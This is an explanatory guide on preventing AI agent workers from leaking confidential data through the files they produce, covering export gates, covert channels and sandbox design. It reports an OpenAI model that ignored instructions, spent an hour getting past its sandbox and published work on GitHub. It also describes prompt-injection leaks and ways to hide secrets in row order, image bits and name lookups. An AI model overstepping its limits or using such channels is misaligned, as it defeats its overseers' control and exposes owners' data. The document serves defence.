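# Stopping an AI worker from leaking data through the files it produces

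## The problem: confidential data inside a legitimate deliverable

Companies now give office and programming work to AI agents, programs in which a language model reads files, runs code and produces something for the person who asked. We call such a program a *worker*, and the files and data it can read during a task its *workspace*. An *artifact* is anything the worker produces for use elsewhere, such as a document, chart, table, archive or change to a code base. An analyst might give a worker a folder of accounts and ask for a summary to send to a client. The folder also holds data the client isn't allowed to see. If any of that data ends up in the summary file, the worker has leaked it, even if it sits in a part of the file that the analyst never opens.

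The usual protection is a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files the worker can access and which outside addresses it can contact. A sandbox without a network connection stops the worker from sending data out itself, but it doesn't stop the user from sharing the artifact, which is often why they wanted it. When the analyst downloads the summary and emails it to someone, any confidential data in it is sent too.

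Confining the worker more tightly is of limited help. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a tool for confining the code that agents run on Linux, acknowledges this limit for hijacked agents. These agents are dangerous because they combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outside. Confining one process cannot separate the three, because a legitimate step often needs them all. Data can also leak without a visible misstep. In an example from *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), a user asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. Every action can match what the user wanted while the text of the email carries sensitive data to someone who should not have it.

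So a control has to apply to the artifact itself. The *export gate* is a component outside the worker's control that every artifact must pass before any recipient gets it. A *recipient* is any person or program that can observe the released artifact, including those the user did not have in mind. *Protected data* is workspace data that the policy forbids a given recipient to receive, so a salary figure may be protected data for the client but not for the finance director.

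### Lampson's confinement problem

This problem is much older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on his own data without the program passing that data to its owner. He assumed that the computer already stops the program, which he called a service, from accessing anything the customer has not granted it. The service can still do its job badly or leak its input. Bad work produces wrong outputs, which the customer can use as evidence to claim his money back, but a leak generally leaves no sign. The same is true of an AI worker, whose report can contain a stolen customer record and still be good, so the user has no reason to complain.

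Lampson wanted to confine an arbitrary program so that it could never leak data, even if confinement stopped it from working. His list of possible leaks begins with the program writing a file into its owner's directory and ends with the program changing the speed of the machine, which another program can observe. The leak most relevant here is through the bill. The customer cannot block the bill because the service's owner must receive it, and a dishonest service can encode data in it. Lampson thought that suitably restricting the form of bills would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but he wrote that reducing it to zero "requires more far-reaching measures."

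Lampson thought total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, would suffice, but he dismissed it as impractical. A more workable rule is that any untrusted program called by a confined program must itself be confined. For the channels that have to stay open, he proposed masking, in which the caller determines everything that goes into them. He noted that a bill can be handled this way because purchase orders already are. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the amount, and the vendor may refuse the job. For side effects such as system load, the operating system must also hold the program to what the caller specified, perhaps by slowing it down. That can use a lot of computing resources, and a customer willing to accept some leakage can use fewer by only limiting the number of bits such a channel can carry.

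Like Lampson's bill, an AI worker's report can carry leaked data, and it has room for far more. Masking is harder to apply to a report because, while a customer can compute a bill in advance, a user who could specify every word and pixel of a report would not need the worker. The gate can fix some things beforehand, such as the file format, the page size or a table's column names. The worker still chooses the prose and figures, so the remaining options are to inspect them or to limit how much data they can carry.

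The two settings also differ in who reads the result. Lampson's customer owned the input data and received the service's output, so nothing in that output could harm him. The user of an AI worker often passes the result on to others, so a file that is harmless for an analyst to read can become a leak when the analyst forwards it.

### The reference monitor

A year before Lampson's note, a panel working for the United States Air Force described what any such checkpoint must be like. The panel studied shared computers whose users held different security clearances, and it assumed that one of those users might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the panel's report, builds on the idea of a *reference monitor*, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set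 three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking.

The mechanism must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard as the mechanism itself. It must also be tamper-resistant, because a check that an attacker can alter offers no protection. Finally, it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they can't know that it works in every case. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* equates this last requirement with being able to prove the mechanism correct.

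Anderson applied the demands to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III, and showed that it did not meet them. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But most of the operating system ran in a state that switched this check off, even when working on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system as a whole could not count as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and penetration teams had already broken into it several times.

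All three requirements apply to the export gate. Every artifact has to go through it, including things few people think of as deliverables, such as an error log that the user pastes into a support request. The worker must have no way to change the gate's code or rules, so a checking script stored in the workspace doesn't qualify. Keeping the gate small will probably be the hardest requirement to meet, because opening office documents, images and archives takes parsing software, which is seldom small.

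A reference monitor decides whether a program may read a file, but it does not check what the program writes after a permitted read. Lampson's problem starts there. The gate can therefore adopt Anderson's three requirements, but it needs its own rule for deciding what may pass.

### Four ways a leak starts

One cause is *prompt injection*, which is text in material the worker reads, written to make it follow someone else's instructions. *Agentic AI Security*, a survey by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), separates direct injection, where the attacker's instructions arrive in the prompt, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants them in a web page, email or file that the agent will process. The survey cites EchoLeak, a flaw found in Microsoft Copilot in mid-2025 that let a prepared email make the assistant send out sensitive data with no action by the user.

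Newer models resist such attacks much better, though not completely. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a public red-teaming benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on single attempts and around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. The higher rate matters because attackers who use email can usually send that many messages.

A leak can also start with a user who is malicious or has been fooled. In February 2026, in a controlled exercise against Anthropic's own staff, a researcher at the company emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The employee ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The prompt read like routine set-up work, but one step told Claude to read the file holding the employee's cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

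The figure measures how reliably one successful prompt worked, not how often employees fall for phishing, but it is still bad. Anthropic classes the episode as direct prompt injection and says its model-level defences did not help because they detect departures from what the user wants, and here the user had typed the instruction. It adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. The credentials left in a network request, so a closed network would have stopped this attempt, but not a prompt that asked for the same data inside the finished deliverable.

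The third cause is a model that disobeys instructions to complete its task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work unattended for long periods. OpenAI gave it the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions say to submit results as a pull request, a proposed code change, on the public site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox and opened pull request #287, a part of the task that earlier models had given up on.

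Nobody had attacked the model, and no user had asked for the disclosure. The artifact was good work, but it was a leak because of who received it. OpenAI closed the request quickly, but that could not take back what other contestants had already seen and copied. Six later record submissions cite the request, including one from a rival company's model, which had read it and built on it.

Carelessness may well be the most common cause. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* reports that the security firm Glow found over 13,000 internal screenshots from more than 300 organisations in public code repositories. Developers had asked coding agents to show that a visual change worked, and reviewers needed before-and-after pictures. The agents worked from a command line, which gave them no way to attach an image to a change in a private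 repository. They instead put the pictures meant for reviewers in a public repository, where anyone on the internet could see them, and linked to them.

TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* describes a case in which pictures showed a utility company's billing records. The pictures were in a developer's personal account, where his employer's security team had not noticed them, and were still public when Glow got in touch.

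Two benchmarks suggest that these were not isolated incidents. Both test *contextual integrity*, the principle that information should go only to recipients who are appropriate for the setting in which someone shared it.

- *AgentCIScope* (2026) gave agents 936 benign tasks. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's own agent framework, completed 96.9% of them and leaked protected information in 45.0% on the first run. Over repeated runs the share of tasks with a leak rose to 54.1%.
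- *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested fifteen agents that operate a computer, and twelve leaked in more than half of their scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7%, while refusing only 1.7%.

The scenarios in *Capable but Careless* target known kinds of failure, so its rates don't measure how often leaks occur in ordinary office work. The differences between agents are more informative. Among agents that completed most of their tasks, the leakage rate when they engaged with the task ranged from 14.0% to 98.3%. A buyer therefore can't infer much about how often an agent leaks data from how capable it is.

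### Why the gate should not depend on the cause

Suppose a customer's address appears in a footnote of a report. An injected instruction, a dishonest employee, or an over-eager or careless model could have put it there. The recipient learns the address in every case. A gate that tried to distinguish these causes would have to infer motives from the worker's transcript, and errors in that inference would carry over into its decisions.

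A defence aimed at one cause also tends to miss the others. A detector for injected instructions would have found nothing in the screenshot cases, which contained none. A check on whether the worker is obeying its user would have approved the phished employee's prompt. Anthropic similarly says that credentials that never enter an agent's sandbox cannot leave it, "regardless of whether the cause is" a user, a resourceful model or an attacker.

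The cause of a leak affects what it looks like. A careless worker leaves data in plain view, where a simple scan has a fair chance of finding it, whereas a worker acting on hostile instructions may hide the data. An owner who faced only carelessness could use a much simpler gate, but to be sure of that, the owner would have to trust every file the worker reads, every user, and a model that the supplier may replace next month. It seems safer to design for concealment and treat the careless leak as the easy case.

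A gate that blocks confidential data regardless of motive will also block a customer record being sent to the customer it describes. Someone with authority then has to make an explicit *release decision* to let the record through.

Training and monitoring the model are still useful because they reduce how often the gate has to catch anything. One of Anthropic's automatic checks stops roughly 83% of over-eager actions before they happen, and the remaining 17% are a reason to have another safeguard behind it. The cause also matters after a leak, because retraining a model and warning staff about phishing fix different problems.

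### The running example

One invented task makes it possible to put numbers on all this. A worker must turn a 60-row table of sales figures into a written report, a chart of 1024×1024 pixels and a CSV file, a plain-text table that any spreadsheet program can open. Anyone who receives these artifacts may see the sales figures. The workspace also contains two things that no recipient may have:

| Protected data | Make-up | Size |
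|---|---|---|
| Customer records | 10,000 records of 200 bytes, 8 bits to the byte | 16,000,000 bits |
| A secret key | 40 random characters from a set of 62 symbols | about 238 bits |

The key has 40 characters, each drawn at random from 62 symbols, so there are 62 to the power of 40 equally likely keys. Each character carries log₂ 62, or about 5.95 bits, which makes the whole key about 238 bits, or just under 30 bytes. Because the key is random, no compression can make it shorter on average. Real customer records contain repetition and would compress, so 16 million bits is an upper limit for them.

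A sensible owner would remove both items from the workspace before starting, but the example leaves them in because owners do not always know what a folder holds and because the two items pose different risks. The customer table is about 67,000 times the size of the key, so an output limit that stops the whole table from leaking may still leave ample room for the key. A partial leak of the table is still harmful, since half of it exposes 5,000 customers. An attacker with half the key would still have to guess about 119 bits, which is far beyond any feasible search, but the whole key may open every system that accepts it.

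## What counts as an exfiltration channel

Whether an artifact leaks anything depends on who receives it and why. The policy behind an export gate must therefore state which data it protects, who may receive it, and for what purpose. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a shopper's home address. Another shopper who asks for it while discussing laptops should not get it, but the delivery team should get it after checkout. The scoring covers both requests, so always withholding the address fails, as does always sharing it.

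Contextual integrity, the theory behind that example, describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the terms on which the sender shares it. Changing any one of these creates a different flow that needs its own justification, according to *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), which examines how AI companies refer users' conversations to the police. A gate's approval therefore applies to a combination of data, recipient and purpose, since the same file can be a proper delivery to one recipient and a leak to another.

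Purpose is easy to leave out of a policy because nothing in the file shows it. But the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes, and restricts further uses that are incompatible with them. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) concludes that lawful access to data does not settle whether a later use is proper. For instance, a support team may need customers' phone numbers to deal with faults, but not to sell upgrades. A gate cannot monitor what the team does with the numbers afterwards, but it can make the requester declare a purpose, and can refuse any combination that the policy does not list.

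Someone has to specify who may receive each sensitive fact. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which describes a privacy system for agents, defines a failure as disclosing a sensitive fact to a recipient outside that fact's "allow-set". The system cannot see the allow-sets and has to infer them from the social context. That may be hard to do reliably, since *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the relevant norms can be difficult to identify in advance when one instruction leads to actions across several services.

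Guessing wrong also means less useful work gets done. In one test in *Capable but Careless*, a separate model that didn't know the task redacted each draft before it went out. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of outputs with all the required content also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%. It seems better for the data's owner to write down the allow-sets before the task starts, and for the gate to treat anything unclassified as protected, though this will hold up some harmless files.

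### Leaks that copy nothing

A recipient can learn protected data from a file that contains none of it. Suppose a report gives the average pay of a four-person team as £50,000, and the next month's report gives £46,000 for the three who remain after one leaves. Neither number is anybody's salary, but (4 × £50,000) − (3 × £46,000) = £62,000, which is what the leaver earned if nobody else's pay changed. A sentence such as "sales fell because our largest hospital customer left in March" may also identify the customer to anyone in the trade, even if it quotes nothing from the customer table.

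Filters that run on finished output have difficulty catching such leaks, so *PrivacyFlow* tries to catch them by simulating, before the agent acts, what a recipient could deduce.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) defines a leak in a way that a program can check. A leak occurs when a channel's content is similar, above a set threshold, to a sensitive field that the task does not require. The allowed fields can differ between channels, so two agents may exchange a field that must not appear in a generated file. Generated files are one of the benchmark's seven channels, but its large-scale tests cover only final answers, messages between agents and shared memory.

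A similarity threshold detects copies and many paraphrases, but not deliberately disguised data. For example, the order of rows in a table can encode a secret key without resembling it.

### A three-part test

A definition that covers disguised data has to start from what the output could reveal. An *exfiltration channel* is any feature of the output that can vary with protected data and that an unauthorised recipient can observe. A feature can be a paragraph, and it can also be the file's size or the minute at which it arrived. The gate has to remove, block or limit a feature if all of the following hold:

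1. The feature can vary with protected data.
2. An unauthorised recipient can observe it.
3. No release decision covers it.

A feature of the output "can vary" with the secret key if a worker trying to leak the key could make that feature differ between two runs of the same task in which only the key changed. Nobody has to show that the worker did this. A feature cannot vary with the key if the gate sets the feature itself, for example by giving every file the same creation date, or if the worker had no access to the key, directly or through anything derived from it.

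An unauthorised recipient may have agreed on a code with the attacker, or may be the attacker, so a file can leak data even if an ordinary reader would notice nothing odd. If the analyst will forward the report to a client, the gate has to apply the test to the client.

Approving the release of particular data to a particular recipient does not approve the release of everything else in the same file. For example, a manager who approves sending the salary table on the first sheet of a workbook has not approved sending a hidden sheet in that workbook.

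The same view of policy appeared in computer security long before AI workers existed. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) lists four earlier definitions of a covert channel and objects that none makes the role of policy clear. It prefers a definition under which a potential communication is covert only if the policy forbids the two parties to communicate. A message to a user with higher clearance can therefore be a covert channel if the policy isolates the two users, but it is authorised if the policy lets people write to those with higher clearance.

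The guide also explains that looking for covert channels is pointless when a program may release whatever its user may release, because a hostile program can then send the data openly. An AI worker that can approve its own releases could do the same, so the authority to approve releases has to stay outside the worker.

### Borderline cases

An error log that a user pastes into a support request can be an exfiltration channel. If a script fails on one customer's record, it may well print that record in the log, which the software vendor's staff then read. The log is a channel because no one approved that disclosure. Deleting the record from the error message doesn't fully close the channel. A message that gives only a line number can point to any of 10,000 lines, so it can carry about 13 bits. If the gate replaces the message with one of eight fixed texts and keeps the details in an internal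 log, the message can still carry three bits.

A refusal to deliver is also an exfiltration channel. The explanation usually leaks more than the refusal itself. For example, "I left out this account because of the pending lawsuit" discloses the lawsuit. But even a refusal without an explanation can leak data, because a worker could deliver or withhold the report depending on what the secret is.

Rounding is a less obvious channel. Every recipient in the running example is allowed to see the sales total, so including it is not a leak. But if the worker can choose between writing 4.18 million and 4.2 million, that choice can depend on the key and reveal information about it. The gate can remove the choice by fixing the number of digits.

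A scratch file full of customer records is not an exfiltration channel if the sandbox destroys it at the end of the task, because no outside recipient sees it. It becomes a channel if the operator sends a copy of the whole sandbox to a contractor for debugging.

### Classes of channel

The simplest channel is a plain copy, where protected data appears in the artifact as it did in the workspace. In one run in *Capable but Careless*, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check a to-do list and send a colleague a quick message with what remained. It sent all twelve items, including four the colleague should not have received. To catch plain copies, the defender first extracts all the text from the artifact and searches it for protected values. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does something similar to score attacks on agents, using scripts that can check the finished deliverables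 for leaked content.

Encoding or compressing the copy defeats a simple search. Searching for a customer's name will not find it in a ZIP archive's raw bytes, or in text encoded with Base64, a common way of writing arbitrary bytes as printable characters. A Base64 block carries at most six bits per character, according to *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026), which describes an output filter from the company Enclawed. At that rate the customer table needs about 2.7 million characters, which should be easy to spot, but the key needs only 40, the same length as the original. The gate should unpack and decode the standard formats, search again, and hold back whatever it cannot open, including encrypted files.

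Many file formats can also hold data that the usual viewer does not show. Workbooks can contain hidden sheets, documents can keep deleted text in their revision history, and pictures and archives can carry metadata or comments. A code repository keeps earlier versions of its files, so a worker that saves a password in one version and deletes it in the next has still leaked it. These places can hold a lot of data. The whole customer table takes up 2 megabytes, which is a normal size for a workbook. The first response is for the gate to rebuild the file as a new one that keeps only the permitted content.

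Other exfiltration channels, called *covert channels*, use features that are not meant to carry information. Text has many of these, and Metere lists invisible characters, look-alike letters from other alphabets, extra spaces and the choice between synonyms. The order of a table's rows and the layout of a page can also carry data. A report with 239 places where two words would do equally well can encode the key. The gate should start by standardizing every choice that doesn't matter to readers, for instance by sorting rows and converting the text to a plain character set. Wording is harder to standardize because readers want the prose itself.

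Images and audio store more precision than people can perceive. A typical picture records the red, green and blue in each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255, and nobody will see the difference between 130 and 131. The worker can therefore hide data in the last binary digit of each number. One minute of CD-quality stereo has about 5.3 million samples, so their lowest bits could hold a third of the customer table. For charts, the best first response is to have the gate draw the picture from the underlying numbers, so that the worker never supplies any pixels. The gate cannot do this for photographs and recordings, so it has to reduce their precision.

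A worker can leak data through the names, sizes, number, order and delivery time of its files if it is free to choose them. A gate that examines files one at a time can miss this because each file may look ordinary. It can also miss a protected figure split into two numbers in separate files, since each number can look random until they are added together. The gate should assign the names and order itself, release files at set times, and check the whole delivery as one output.

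The last class is links that point outside the output folder. A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to a file somewhere else. A worker can leave one in the output folder that points to the customer table, and a packaging program that follows the link will put the table into the archive, even though the worker copied nothing. If the packaging program has wider access than the worker, the archive may include files that the worker could not open. A gate should reject such links or check that every file it packs is actually stored in the output folder. Web links in a document are a different problem because they can send data when someone opens the file.

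### Capacity and priorities

Almost everything about a report could vary with protected data, so knowing that channels exist does not tell a defender where to begin. Millen (1987) criticized one family of information-flow models of the time for showing only whether information flowed, not how fast. A channel's *capacity* is the number of bits it can carry per artifact or per unit of time.

The US standards body NIST has a control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, for identifying potential covert channels and estimating their maximum bandwidth. None of NIST's standard baselines includes this control, not even the one for high-impact systems, so an organisation can meet its baseline without making these estimates.

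The order of the rows in the sales table shows how much room a harmless-looking feature can have. The worker can put any of the 60 rows first, any of the remaining 59 second, and so on. If all the rows are different, that gives 60 × 59 × … × 1 possible orders, written 60!, and the capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm:

log₂(60!) ≈ 272 bits

The 238-bit key therefore fits into the order of the rows, and even a table of 55 rows would be enough. The recipient sees only correct sales figures, and a search for the key finds nothing.

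Sorting the table by a fixed rule removes this channel, provided the rule leaves no ties. Suppose the gate sorts only by region, and there are four regions with 15 rows each. The worker can still arrange the rows freely within each region, which leaves 4 × log₂(15!), or about 161 bits, enough for about two thirds of the key. The gate should sort by every column in turn, so that only identical rows can tie, and swapping identical rows changes nothing.

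The chart has far more room. It has 1024 × 1024 pixels with three colour values each, so its lowest bit plane (the last binary digit of every value) holds 3,145,728 bits. That is enough for 1,966 complete records, about a fifth of the 16-million-bit customer table, or for more than 13,000 copies of the key. These figures assume an uncompressed customer table and an image format that preserves every pixel exactly, such as PNG. If the records compressed to a fifth of their length, nearly the whole table would fit in one chart.

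The next table compares these features with some smaller ones, assuming that the worker repeats the task as often as necessary and that the same unauthorised recipient sees every result.

| Feature | Capacity per task | Tasks to leak the key | Tasks to leak the customer table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sheet of 2 megabytes | 16,000,000 bits | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest bit plane of the chart | 3,145,728 bits | 1 | 6 |
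| Order of 60 distinct rows | about 272 bits | 1 | about 59,000 |
| Size of one file, with about a million possible sizes | about 20 bits | 12 | about 800,000 |
| Order of the three artifacts | about 2.6 bits | 93 | about 6.2 million |
| Whether anything arrives | 1 bit | 239 | 16 million |

An owner who is mainly worried about losing the whole customer table can concentrate on the hidden parts of files, attached or encoded data, and media, because only these have room for megabytes. A worker that could leak data only through the order of rows would need tens of thousands of tasks to leak the whole table. It could still leak a name or an account number in a single task, so the smaller channels matter if individual records are sensitive.

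The key, by contrast, is small enough to fit almost anywhere. If it doesn't fit into one feature, it may fit into several, because the capacities of independent features add up. Twelve leftover features of 20 bits each can hold it. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* makes a similar distinction between systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information gets out and systems that fail only if information leaks continuously at a high enough rate.

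Long-run rates can be badly misleading for short secrets. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, show this with an invented channel in which the first bit takes one unit of time to send, the second two, the third four, and so on. Its average rate falls towards zero as messages get longer, so its formal capacity is zero, but it can send a four-bit message without error in 15 units of time. They propose adding a "small message criterion", which sets how much leakage a system will tolerate based on the message's length, how long it takes to leak and how accurately it arrives.

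Time is the easiest factor for a key owner to control. If the only open channel carries one bit a day and the owner replaces the key every 30 days, an attacker learns at most 30 bits of each key and still has about 208 bits to guess. This schedule doesn't protect against leaks through the row order, which can carry the whole key in one afternoon's report.

### The one-bit floor

Even if the gate closes every other channel, the recipient can still see whether an artifact arrived. A worker that can affect this can leak a bit of the secret by delivering the report if the bit is 1 and failing if it is 0. Metere allows for this from the start and aims only to make the leak too slow to be useful, not to prove that a secret cannot leak.

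Making the gate stricter cannot remove this bit, because a worker can signal a failure by putting something in the file that the gate is sure to block. Sending a standard notice whenever there is no report would not help either, because the recipient can tell a notice from a report. The channel would close only if the output did not depend on the worker at all, and then there would be no reason to use the worker.

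Moskowitz and Kang analyse the same problem in a database that keeps several copies of its data. An update goes through only if every user with a vote agrees to it. A user with secret data can always block an update by rejecting it, so a user without clearance who requests the update can read one bit from the outcome. Other users sometimes reject updates for their own reasons, which makes the signal less reliable. The system could add random rejections to make it even less reliable, but honest users' updates would then fail more often. By the paper's formula, if 15 users each reject an update one time in ten, it takes nearly five attempts on average to get one through.

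Random failures would be just as unwelcome in a service that writes reports. Retrying failed tasks before telling the recipient helps somewhat because it hides a single failure, but a worker can still send a signal by failing on every attempt.

Each task can leak at least one bit, and more if the recipient also sees how late the report was, how many attempts it took or which reason the gate gave. The speed of the leak also depends on how often tasks run. At one bit per task, leaking the key would take more than four years if a person asks for one report a week, but about 20 hours if an automated job runs every five minutes.

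Leaking one bit in a single task usually does little harm. It halves the number of possible keys, which still leaves an attacker with 2²³⁷ to try, and it reveals almost nothing about 10,000 customers. The leak is serious only when the secret is itself a yes or no answer, such as whether a takeover will go ahead or whether a named person is a patient at a clinic. One missing report could then disclose the whole secret, so an owner who cannot accept that risk has to keep the answer out of the workspace.

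## Setting up the sandbox so that everything leaves through one gate

The owner first limits what the worker can read, because the worker cannot leak what it never had, whether that is a yes-or-no answer or 10,000 customer records. The owner then closes every exit from the sandbox but one and builds a gate there. The gate protects very little if the sandbox also has an open network connection, and it has far more to catch if the workspace holds data the worker doesn't need.

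### Reducing what the worker can read

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine can access only the folders on the real computer that Cowork *mounts*, which are the one the user selects and a settings folder. The user's choice of folder therefore largely determines what can leak.

In the running example, the owner could copy the 60 rows of sales figures into an empty folder and mount only that folder. This takes a minute or two and keeps the customer table and the key out of the sandbox, so nothing about the report, chart or CSV file can depend on either. Mounting the whole company folder and telling the worker to open one file doesn't give the same protection, because an injected instruction can get it to open the others.

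Inputs should be read-only where possible. Cowork offers three modes: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. Write access can also let data out, because anything the worker writes to a folder that synchronises with colleagues' computers will be copied to them. Anthropic advises following links before checking the path, because a program that checks first can approve a path inside the mounted folder and then follow a link to a file outside it.

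Coding agents are harder to restrict because they need compilers, interpreters and scripts from all over the machine. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs AI agents on code repositories. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, it mounts the machine's entire file system read-only and then covers selected folders with empty ones. The agent can use the machine's tools without anyone installing them again, but any sensitive folder that nobody thought to cover stays readable. That may be acceptable on a fresh machine that holds little else, but would be a poor choice on an employee's laptop.

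Many tasks need a password or an access token, but the worker can often do them without holding it. A *credential proxy* is a program outside the sandbox that adds the credential to the worker's request, forwards the request and returns the reply. GitHub keeps the tokens for the language model in such a proxy, and a separate gateway holds the credentials for the agent's other tools. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a token for that session only, which has fewer rights and can be revoked without affecting the user's credentials.

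A proxy protects the credential but not the data it gives access to. If the secret key is kept in a proxy, nothing in the report can depend on it. But if the key opens the customer database and the proxy forwards any query, the worker can fetch all 10,000 records. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns against treating its model proxy as a check on who is calling, because arbitrary code may already be running in the agent's environment. The proxy should therefore accept only the requests the task needs, such as one fixed query that returns the sales figures.

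### Closing the other exits

A worker that writes a report from local files needs no network, so the sandbox should refuse every connection that the owner has not specifically allowed. The connection to the language model is hard to avoid, because the model usually runs on a supplier's servers, and whatever the worker reads goes there. The owner has to either name the supplier as an authorised recipient in the policy or run the model in-house.

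Data can leak through name resolution, which is easy to overlook. Before a program connects to a site, it asks a name server for the site's numerical address. If the local name server doesn't know the address, it passes the question on, possibly to a server run by the domain's owner. An outsider can therefore receive the question even if a firewall blocks the connection. A domain name can have up to 253 characters, so one question can hold the 40-character key.

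The safest arrangement is to give the sandbox no name server. If the worker needs certain sites, it can pass their names to a proxy outside the sandbox, which looks up only names on an approved list. GitHub's firewall sends the agent's web traffic through a proxy with such a list. An owner who copies this design should still check that ordinary name lookups cannot bypass the proxy.

Programming tasks often need software packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python. These registries also accept uploads from anyone with an account, and whoever runs one can see which package names a worker requests. A company can avoid both problems with an internal copy that only serves downloads. If a package is missing, the internal copy must report that instead of forwarding the request to the public registry, which would send the package name outside.

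Logs, crash reports and usage statistics also leave the sandbox, often through a service that long predates the AI worker. Any of this data that leaves the organisation has to go through the gate too.

Storage that survives a task can also leak data, because a later task with different recipients may read it. GitHub's agents can keep a memory between runs, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sorts this memory by how much the system trusts the run that wrote it. High-trust runs cannot read what low-trust runs stored, so that an outsider cannot poison them. Low-trust runs can read what high-trust runs stored, however, so they could publish a private fact from a high-trust run. To prevent that, the owner needs a separate store for each group of recipients.

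### Why an allowed address grants everything reachable there

Owners usually control network access with an *allowlist*, a list of addresses that the worker may contact. Each entry lets the worker use every function at that address, including functions the owner didn't consider when adding the address.

Anthropic learned from an outside report about Cowork that data can leak through an address on the allowlist. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so the allowlist included their address. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The network proxy let the upload through because the destination was on the list, and the files arrived in the attacker's account.

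The sandbox had worked as designed. Its proxy checked which company's servers would receive the data but not which customer's account, and in this case the recipient depended on the account. Logs may not help afterwards either. Anthropic notes that a log of such a leak shows only a successful call the worker was allowed to make.

To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's servers. It passes only requests that carry the session's token, so a request with the attacker's key fails. It also blocks request headers that would make the server fetch something itself. Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, a proxy on the same machine as the worker is easier to tamper with than one outside it, and an attacker who took full control of the virtual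 machine might bypass the proxy.

Anthropic now suggests treating an allowlist entry as a grant of capabilities. For example, access to a code-hosting site lets a worker publish to any repository it has a key for, including an attacker's. Before adding an address, the owner should find out what a worker could upload or publish there and to whose account, and allow only particular operations on particular accounts. Tools hosted by other companies need repeated review, because their behaviour can change after the owner approves them.

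### Building the export gate

With the other exits closed, the worker can deliver its work only by leaving files in a folder. The gate then handles the files as follows.

1. Before the task, create an empty output folder on a storage volume of its own. Most file systems let a file have a second name, called a hard link, but only within one volume. A separate volume therefore stops the worker from making an input file appear in the output folder under a new name.
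2. Write a *manifest*, a list of the files that the delivery must contain. In the running example it lists one report, one chart and one CSV file, with names that the worker cannot choose.
3. When the work is finished, stop the worker and every process it started. A process left running in the background could replace a file after the gate has checked it.
4. Take a snapshot, which is a frozen copy of the folder, and use only that from here on.
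5. Accept only regular files that the manifest names. Refuse symbolic links, subfolders and special files such as named pipes, which look like files but deliver whatever another program feeds into them.
6. Check the type, size and number of the files. Judge the type by the content, because the worker can give any file a name ending in ".csv".
7. Scan the files and rebuild them where possible, then compute a *hash* of each result. A hash is a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever any byte of the file changes.
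8. Compute the hash again at the moment of release, and release the file only if the two match. The recipient then gets exactly the bytes that the gate approved.
9. If any step fails, release nothing. A missing file, an unknown type, a crash or a check that takes too long all count as failures.

Tight size limits are useful because they cap a leak however the worker hides the data. The contents of a file of *n* bytes can carry at most 8*n* bits. A plain bar chart of 1024×1024 pixels usually compresses to well under 100 kilobytes, so the gate can set the limit at that size. The chart can then carry at most 800,000 bits, about a quarter of what the lowest bit plane alone could hold without a limit. That is still enough for 500 customer records, or about 2,500 if they compress to a fifth of their length. An 8-kilobyte limit on the CSV file would leave room for 60 rows of sales figures while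 restricting a leak to 40 uncompressed customer records, but no such limit would stop the worker from leaking the 30-byte key.

The gate blocks the whole delivery when one file fails because, if it released the three files independently, the recipient could see any of eight combinations, which would give the worker three bits per task to signal with. Releasing all or nothing leaves one bit. The details of a failure should go only to the owner, who can decide whether to correct the task and run it again.

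### Isolating the gate's own parsers

The gate has to open files that the worker may have built to attack it. A *parser*, the part of a program that interprets a file format, can contain bugs that let a crafted file take control of the program. If that program can also release files, the worker gains that ability too.

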